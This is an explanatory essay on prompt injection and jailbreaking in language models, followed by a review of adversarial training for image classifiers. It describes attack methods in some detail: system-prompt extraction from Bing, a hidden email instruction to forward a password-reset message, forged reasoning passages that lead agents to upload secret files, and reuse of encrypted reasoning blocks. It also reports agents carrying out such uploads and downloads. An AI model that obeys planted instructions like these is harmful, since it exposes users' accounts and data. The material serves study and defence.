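Willison hoped that language models could get something similar, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate fields for the instruction and the input, and that text in the input field could still override the instruction. Separate fields don't help much if the model reads both as one list of tokens. By April 2023 Willison thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

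Other repairs also failed quickly. Goodside tried putting the text to be translated inside quotation marks in a standard data format, and GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence correctly. Brian Mastenbrook then got past this defense with an input that imitated the format, so that the first translation seemed to have ended and a new task begun. Some people suggested having a second model look for attacks, but an attacker can write instructions for that model too.

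Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quoted the programmer known as Glyph on why the fixes for SQL injection don't work for prompt injection. SQL injection exploits a mistake in syntax that can be corrected, but English has no formal syntax for separating instructions from data. Willison added that a protection that works 99% of the time only delays an attacker, who will look for the other 1%, and that developers must retest whenever they switch to a new version of the model.

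In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection expect a similar fix. A language model predicts the next token from text, without the distinction a database makes between commands and data, and he thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was.

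David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, which in computer security means a program with special permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do, and to use a different technology where they can't accept the remaining risk.

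His argument shows that there is no guarantee a language model will keep the two apart, but it gives little indication of how often a model trained to heed the marker tokens will confuse them. The history of SQL injection is not very reassuring either. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare only after years of breaches had pushed developers into better habits, even though SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a complete fix.

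### Which attacks count as injection?

Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the developer. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes this distinction, which Willison drew in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because by 2024 many people were using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaks such as DAN. He says an attack isn't prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

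That last test settles few cases today, because almost every chatbot product puts a system prompt in front of the user's messages. Anyone who types a DAN prompt into one is therefore also joining untrusted text to trusted text. It is more useful to distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker has to defeat, which is the task somebody gave the model in a prompt injection and the model's training to refuse in a jailbreak.

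OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. In Real Python's summary of that entry, a jailbreak is a prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols altogether. Many writers also distinguish *direct* injection, where the user supplies the instructions, from *indirect* injection, where a third party puts them in a web page, document or other content that the system reads.

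The broad usage suits a developer listing everything that could go wrong. All the text reaches the model in one stream, any of it may change what the model does, and the developer is responsible for the result whoever wrote the text. The broad usage also reflects how the same trick can often serve as either a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

The narrow usage is better for choosing a defence or reading a test result. A model that ignores commands planted in web pages may still explain how to make a weapon to a user who asks in the right way. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* accepts the logic of OWASP's grouping but complains that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean. (Pillar is itself a vendor of AI security.)

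Even specialists have disagreed over particular cases. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes an argument on X that started when Goodside presented an attack using invisible text and another well-known jailbreaker questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison's explanation in that discussion helped change the article author's mind.

### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the twelve emails that arrived overnight. The assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, and its tools let it search, read and send mail. The model calls the mail tool, which adds the text of the emails to the model's input, alongside the user's request.

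Eleven of the emails are ordinary. The twelfth comes from a stranger and contains a passage written for the assistant and hidden from human readers, for example in white letters on a white background. The passage tells the assistant to find a recent password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. The stranger needs only the user's email address to do this. He has no account with the assistant and never talks to it.

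The assistant may follow the passage, which lets the attacker take over one of the user's accounts. It may instead notice the passage and refuse to continue, saying it can't help with harmful requests. This protects the password, but the user, who asked for nothing harmful, doesn't get a summary, and anyone who can send an email could block the assistant in this way.

The user needs a summary of the mail, perhaps with a line saying that the twelfth message contains instructions aimed at an AI assistant. The assistant should treat those instructions as a fact about that email. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that content that arrives through a tool should be "incorporated, but never obeyed".

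If the same user asks for help breaking into a former partner's mailbox and presents the request as a scene in a novel, that is a jailbreak. It differs from the hostile email in almost every respect.

| | The user's forbidden request | The stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider |
| Victim | The former partner | The user |
| Route | The user's own message | Content that the assistant reads while working |
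| What the attacker has to defeat | Safety training and filters | The model's ability to tell the user's request from the material |
| Right response | Refuse | Finish the summary and take no orders from the email |
| Cost of a needless refusal | One unanswered question | A failed task, which may be all the attacker wanted |

The difference can also be written down. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$. If $x$ is a jailbreak, $f(x)$ should be a refusal, and much the same refusal will do for thousands of different attacks. For an injection, let $t$ be the task, $d$ the material and $a$ the text that the attacker has added to it. The aim is roughly

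$$f(t,\, d + a) \approx f(t,\, d)$$

so the answer should serve the user as well as it would have done without the attack. The right answer is different for every task, and a developer who wants to train a model to behave this way has to supply it each time.

The formula is only rough because the added text sometimes belongs in the answer. GPT-3 was supposed to translate Goodside's hostile sentence. A good summary may mention the stranger's passage, and it should mention a colleague's request for figures by Friday, which is also an instruction.

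The model also can't always ignore instructions in the material it reads. If the user writes "do what Anna asks in her email", the model should follow Anna's instructions, because the user has passed them on. Forwarding a password-reset message is also proper when the user asks for it, so to handle the hostile email properly, the model has to keep track of who asked. By contrast, breaking into a stranger's mailbox is wrong for nearly anyone who asks, so a model can learn to recognise such requests mainly by their content.

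### From Bing to the boiler

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, told it to ignore its earlier instructions and copy out the text at the start of the conversation. Bing printed a long list of Microsoft's rules, including its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the rules by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine.

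These were direct injections, since the attackers typed the instructions themselves and the only victim was the company that had deployed the model. Such attacks can be hard to distinguish from jailbreaks. Bing broke a rule, but the rule came from Microsoft's system prompt and concerned a harmless secret. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that OWASP has long advised developers never to treat a system prompt as a secret.

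Bing could also read web pages, and that made a more serious attack possible. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described it later the same month in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, the paper that gave indirect prompt injection its name. An attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot and can instead plant instructions where the chatbot will read them. In one demonstration, Bing's chatbot read a page that a user had open in Microsoft's browser, and text hidden in the page made it try to coax personal information out of the user. The researchers also built small test applications on OpenAI's models, including an email assistant that a hostile message could instruct to forward the message to the user's contacts.

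Prompt injection could do more damage as chatbots gained more powerful tools. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. His web page contained one plain sentence asking the computer to download and run a program. Claude did so, and the program gave him control of the machine. Willison described this as about the simplest attack that could possibly work.

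In a 2025 demonstration similar to the hostile email, Ben Nassi and colleagues attacked assistants that were already in public use. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, a single email invitation could let an attacker locate the victim, steal data and even turn on a boiler. These effects are much more serious than a rude translation, but the attack exploits the same weakness that Goodside found.

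Students or researchers carried out all the cases since Bing, and there are fewer recorded attacks by criminals than the attention to the subject might suggest. For the 2026 edition of its list, published in August, OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents and classified 6,639 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the list for the third time. But the incidents made up only a quarter of the score, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Respan writes that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had been based only on the number of incidents.

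The project's leaders think that companies defend themselves so hard that few clean attacks reach the public databases. Other explanations fit equally well. Victims may not notice an attack hidden in a web page, or the databases may file it under its consequences, such as a data leak. Prompt injection's first place in the list therefore reflects what practitioners fear, and the number of successful attacks remains unknown.

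### When one attack carries the other

The two attacks often work together. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques but notes that an injection can jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking methods can help an injection succeed. The 2022 Twitter bot is an early example. Users diverted it from its developer's task, and some then used it to produce a threat.

A command on a web page doesn't come from the user, and it may also ask for something the model has learned not to do for anybody. The attacker then has to overcome both reasons for the agent to refuse. Ye and colleagues tested such a case with an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of passwords and other secrets. The user asked it to summarise a web page and warned it not to execute malicious commands found there.

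The researchers hid one of two texts in each of 100 Wikipedia pages. The first was a command, written as if by the user, to send the secret file to an outside server. Five of the six OpenAI models tested tried to send the file in 0 to 2% of cases, and the smallest open model, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 26%. The second text was the same command plus a paragraph that imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. With this text, the rate rose to between 56% and 70% for all six models.

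In one transcript, the agent first notes that it is not allowed to upload secrets, then accepts the forged paragraph's conclusion and uploads the file. The forged paragraph works like a jailbreak because its argument leads the model to break a rule, but it reaches the model through a web page that the user only wanted summarised.

The reverse happened in a case from August 2026. AI companies don't show the full reasoning of their best models, but some return it to the customer's software in encrypted blocks, which the software sends back with the next request. Models of the same family shared a key, so a block produced by one model also worked with another, and even in another user's session. The jailbreak relied on this to make Claude Haiku 4.5 copy out a stronger model's reasoning.

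Willison reports that the researchers also used the encrypted blocks for prompt injection. They got one model to think about sending data to an outside server, then gave the block containing that thought to a second model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions delivered this way. The companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

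### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye and colleagues attribute the power of a paragraph of fake reasoning, even inside markers that label it as web page content, to *role confusion*. They propose that a model judges where a text comes from largely by how it sounds, and much less by the markers around it. The model therefore gives text that sounds like the user the user's authority, and trusts text that sounds like its own reasoning as it trusts its own conclusions.

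Their evidence starts with the jailbreak that justifies a forbidden answer by the colour of the user's shirt. In this attack, the user is the attacker and there is no planted web page. For each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, the researchers had another language model write a passage of forged reasoning. Without these passages, the six models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests. With them, three models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%.

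A sceptic could suspect that rewriting the passages in ordinary language, which cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, simply made the arguments less convincing. But the arguments seem to have mattered little in the first place. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the models can hardly have been weighing them. Small changes of style also had large effects on gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the phrase "The user", with which such reasoning often begins, lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%, and turning the clipped sentences into ordinary prose lowered it to 26%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the unaltered attack on this model above 80%, so the order of these figures is more reliable than their exact size.)

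To see what happens inside the network, the researchers built *role probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a network computes at a token and predicts some property from them. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system prompt, user, private reasoning, answer and tool output. The words were identical in every version, so a probe could learn only the trace that the markers leave in the network. For a token $t$ with internal numbers $h_t$, the paper defines

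$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability the probe gives to the token being part of the user's message. It defines "CoTness" in the same way for private reasoning, often called the chain of thought, and "Toolness" for tool output.

The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes, the model's private reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. When they removed all the markers, it was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning's CoTness was 85% and its Userness only 2%. Although the probes were not trained to detect style, they scored text written in the style of reasoning almost the same as text marked as reasoning.

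The test more relevant to injections into agents put users' messages from 200 conversations inside the markers for tool output. If the markers alone determined the scores, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Toolness with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
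| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The markers had some effect, but the style of the text had a much larger one. These measurements help answer the question that the NCSC's argument left unsettled, at least for four open models of moderate size. The researchers could not examine GPT-5's internals this way, and larger models may separate the roles more clearly.

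The probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers sorted 626 jailbreak attempts, half of them with rewritten passages, into groups by the CoTness of the forged text. Attempts in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group 90%. The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning.

The rewriting experiment can't test commands that pose as a user's, because users have no common style to remove. The researchers instead wrote 212 framings for one fixed command, some of which simply claimed that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts on an agent, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. This evidence is weaker than the rewriting experiment, since a framing that raises Userness may also make the command clearer or more urgent. Still,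 the researchers measured Userness only on the command's words, which never changed, and higher Userness went with more success even among framings that made the same claim.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by memorizing what known attacks look like. They predict that models will learn to detect forged reasoning too, and that attackers will then switch to another disguise. The claim about memorization is harder to establish than the role confusion itself. The ordinary injections in their web-page test almost always failed on five of six models, and this resistance to familiar attacks is useful even if memorization explains it.

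But in the case of the hostile email, a model that has learned to refuse every request to send a file elsewhere will also refuse a user who really wants to send one. It can avoid this only if it can distinguish the user's requests from those in the email.

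## What did adversarial training achieve for image classifiers?

An image classifier has a simpler job than an assistant that reads someone's email. It picks one label for a picture from a fixed list, and a person can say beforehand which label is right. Researchers have been attacking these classifiers and testing defences for them since 2013, so image classification has the longest record of what adversarial training can do and what its drawbacks are.

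In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for a very small change that would make it choose another label. They found one for every picture and every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. The researchers named such inputs *adversarial examples*.

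Random changes have a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after the researchers added so much random noise that people could barely read the digits. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also worked on other networks, including networks trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore use a substitute network to prepare an attack without seeing the real one.

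Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, which slightly reduced a small network's errors on ordinary digits. But their method of finding the examples was slow, and large-scale training needed a much faster one.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster method and explained why tiny changes matter so much. A very simple classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and chooses between two labels by whether the total is above or below zero. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or $n = 3072$ values in all. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, the weights have an average size of $m = 0.01$, and the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is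 eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the same way, and the score moves by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n = \frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

A picture with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46 and gets the wrong label, though no pixel has visibly changed. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel out. The score would typically move by about 0.017, because the sum would grow with the square root of $n$ instead of with $n$. Random noise is therefore much less harmful than an attack. An attacker can also move the score further in a picture with more pixels, even if the limit per value stays the same.

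The attacker has to compute the directions for a neural network, because it has no single list of weights to read them from. Training uses a *loss* $L$, a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to the right label. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the picture, written $\nabla_x L$, measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

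The linear case is a good guide to how small changes add up, but real networks are less linear than it assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many regions between a picture and its adversarial version, with the network following a different linear rule in each. A single step based on the gradient at the original picture can therefore miss the worst change, and this limitation turned out to matter a great deal for training.

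The fast method made adversarial training practical. At every training step, Goodfellow and colleagues computed new adversarial examples against the current network and gave ordinary and attacked pictures equal weight. The error rate on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error on ordinary digits fell slightly too. Training with random noise of the same size, instead of changes chosen to cause errors, barely helped and left the error on attacked digits between 86% and 90%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

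### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what adversarial training should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the attacker's change to the picture. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, in this case those that move no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for the permitted change with the highest loss. The minimum outside represents the trainer's search for weights that make that highest loss, averaged over all pictures, as low as possible.

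The formula defines a threat model precisely. If the worst loss for a picture is small enough, no permitted change to that picture can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute the worst loss exactly for a large network, and an approximate search can miss a change that would fool the network.

Mądry and colleagues searched with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

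$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which brings any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to it. On colour pictures the researchers used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One step of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their right labels, and move every pixel value by a random amount within the limit. A value of 100 may start at 105, say.
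2. Run the network on the altered pictures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and bring back any value now more than 8 from the original. If the gradient keeps pointing downwards, the value that started at 105 goes to 103, 101 and so on, and stops at 92.
4. Do the last two things seven times in all.
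5. Run the network on the finished adversarial pictures, compute the gradient with respect to the *weights*, and adjust the weights so that the network gives the original labels a higher probability.

Nobody has to label the new pictures. A picture of a horse still shows a horse after its pixels are altered slightly, so the original label still applies.

The attack steps make adversarial training require more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network, to get the answer, and one backward pass, to get the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). With seven attack steps, it takes about eight times as much. *Adversarial Training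 for Free!* (2019) reports that Mądry and colleagues' training run took about four days on one graphics processor.

That estimate of eleven times is slightly too high, because an attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the arithmetic for a common version of the method with ten attack steps. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes 3 and an attack step takes 2. The ten attack steps take 20 units and the remaining work takes 7, for a total of 27, which is nine times the compute of an ordinary training step.

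Researchers have looked for ways to make adversarial training faster. *Adversarial Training for Free!* uses the same backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels and update the weights, but *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that this took more than ten hours for a task that ordinary training finishes in minutes. Attacking with a single large step takes even less computation, but it can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that when large changes were permitted, a network trained this way learned to recognise only the narrow set of changes that one step produces, and had no resistance to PGD. The problem persists in recent work. The main fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard, and a slower method with several attack steps still did better.

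Mądry and colleagues had evidence that seven or twenty steps find something close to the worst change. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They inferred that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. This was not a proof, because they could not rule out a much worse change in some isolated spot. But others could test their inference, since if it was right, networks trained against PGD would also withstand gradient attacks that nobody had invented yet.

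The network also has to be big enough. An adversarially trained network must give the same label to a picture and to everything in the small box around it, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. When the researchers trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned the same label to every picture, even though ordinary training had worked on networks of that size.

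### From 46% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Most of the results are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 test images. The usual threat model strongly favours the attacker, who has the network's weights, may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures. Attackers without the weights did much worse. When they altered the pictures using an independently trained copy of the adversarially trained network, it got 64.2% right. When they used a network with ordinary training instead, it got 86.0% right, almost as many as with no attack.

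Later results come mostly from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard and found that none of the 98 models listed for this CIFAR-10 test dates from after 2024, and that the most robust classifies 75.28% of the attacked pictures correctly.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Attack |
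|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Top of RobustBench, from Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |
| People, estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues | not estimated | 90.46% | pictures that AutoAttack made against the 2024 network |

Adversarial training gave large and lasting protection against a strong attacker, but it still left one picture in four vulnerable, even on a task with only ten classes and tiny photographs. An attacker who can choose the picture would have little trouble finding a vulnerable one.

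Would more computing power close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial training pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ the number of training pictures. The loss here combines mistakes on ordinary and attacked pictures. The exponents are small, so the returns diminish quickly. Halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large. The final 0.48 remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, and by the researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy it corresponds to about 90% on attacked pictures.

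Their best network trained on 500 million images, nearly all of them made by image generators because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, close to a billion times what that network needed. On 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024, this would take about 3,000 years. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude may be far off, but the conclusion that scaling up current methods won't be enough doesn't depend on the exact figure.

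The figure for humans is a rough estimate. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network, and the estimate assumes that people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the result doesn't show how well people would do if a computer could search for their weaknesses.

The study revealed a flaw in the test. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly showed what the label said, and some now looked like a different animal or vehicle. The network was marked wrong for answers that a person might well have given. Leaving these pictures out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

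### What the protection costs

Besides requiring more computing, adversarial training causes more mistakes on pictures that nobody has attacked. Papers on robust networks rarely compare them with the best ordinary networks, but Bunzel compared all 186 on RobustBench with those. The last column below compares each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

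| Test | Limit per value | Average accuracy, ordinary pictures | Average accuracy, attacked pictures | Average loss on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary network of the same design and used the figure for a related design instead. With exact matches only, the average losses are 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points, so using related designs makes a real difference only on CIFAR-100.

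The best robust networks lose less accuracy, but the most robust CIFAR-10 network still gets 6.4% of ordinary pictures wrong, about 13 times the best ordinary network's 0.5%. A company that switched to the robust network would accept those extra mistakes in exchange for protection against attacks it may never face.

One explanation for the loss is that a normal network uses every cue that helps, including many faint ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes research finding that adversarially trained networks tend to rely only on features strongly linked to the right label. Faint cues help on average, but an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes, as in the linear example, so an adversarially trained network learns not to use them.

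This loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures partly explains a puzzling result in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested changes of up to 16/255, prepared on one ordinary ImageNet network, against other networks. An adversarially trained network got 40 to 50% of the altered pictures wrong, depending on the attack, while the error of one ordinary network ranged from 37% to 88%. Under the weaker attacks, some ordinary networks made fewer mistakes than the adversarially trained one. But the count includes every wrong label, so many of the adversarially trained network's errors were probably on pictures it would have got wrong anyway.

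### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes in the set $S$. Its resistance to other changes is much less reliable.

Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their MNIST network drop sharply when changes to the images went just beyond the limit used in training. Training with a higher limit doesn't easily solve this, because the task itself becomes harder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for separate small networks, each trained with PGD at a different limit and tested with AutoAttack at that same limit. The network for 8/255 got 46.95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, the one for 16/255 got 22.29%, and the one for 32/255 got 11.48%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

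An attacker may also follow a different rule about what counts as a small change. The limit of 8/255 applies to each value separately and is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. RobustBench has another test with an $\ell_2$ limit, which restricts the square root of the sum of all squared changes to 0.5. This limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, about 16 times as much as the first limit allows, if all the others stay the same. But changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, far above 0.5. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so training on only one of them leaves out some of the changes an attacker could make under the other.

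Some protection carries over. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained only with a limit on the change to each pixel value, also withstood fairly large $\ell_2$ changes. But reviewers have repeatedly found such protection weak. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that a model becomes only as robust as the attack it trained on, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the failure to transfer between threat models among the method's main weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models on several measures of change and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between the measures. All of these measures concern small changes to pixel values, so none covers a sticker on a road sign or a photograph taken from an odd angle.

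The evidence so far comes from attacks that failed, and a better attack could still succeed. Randomised smoothing instead gives a provable guarantee, and RobustBench cites Cohen and colleagues' 2019 work on it as an example. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them all and takes a vote. A small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the share of votes only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, above one half, then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32. The guarantee holds against every attack within that radius, apart from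 a small chance of error because $p$ is estimated from a sample. However, each answer requires many runs of the network, the noise makes pictures harder to classify, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defences called the Shadow Attack, which doesn't contradict the proof because it uses changes that are larger than the certified ones but still look natural.

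### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training earned its reputation largely because so many other defences failed. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can score well in tests by making the gradient useless, which researchers call *gradient masking*. For example, a program might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves the rounded version the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

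Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences that cause this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, some make the gradient missing or wrong, for example by rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs each time. A third type passes the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The researchers developed a technique against each type, tried them on nine defences just accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven. According to *FreeLB* (2019), they also checked adversarial training with PGD and confirmed that it did not depend on obfuscated gradients.

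By then Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they examined, although most of the inventors had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. The researchers concluded that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, because someone has to understand how a defence works and adjust the attack to it.

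Across these three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed. The researchers did not choose the 32 at random, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs partly to show a variety of strategies, so this isn't a failure rate for defences in general. Still, reviewers at top conferences had accepted many of these defences based on the inventors' own tests, and the same thing later happened with defences for language models. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes adversarial training's performance as unimpressive, but counts it among the few defences that kept any advantage once attackers adapted.

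Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the attack used in training is weak. *FreeLB* cites research showing that training with too few PGD steps leaves the loss so jagged around each picture that a stronger attack can break the network. Each adversarially trained model therefore needs its own test. For the same reason, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack, to find the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each model.

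### The conditions behind the result

Adversarial training worked as well as it did on images because the problem had several helpful features. Anyone who wants to use it elsewhere can check how many of these features the new problem shares.

- A short formula states what the attacker may change. "No value by more than 8/255" leaves no doubt about which attacks count, and the training and the test can use the same limit.
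- The right answer survives the attack and costs nothing to obtain, because each attacked picture keeps its original label. Even here this failed for some 7% of the test pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.
- Pixel values can change in tiny steps, so the gradient shows the attacker, and therefore the trainer, how to make a picture worse.
- The search comes close to the worst case. PGD reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 starting points, while training on one-step attacks produced networks that a better search could break.
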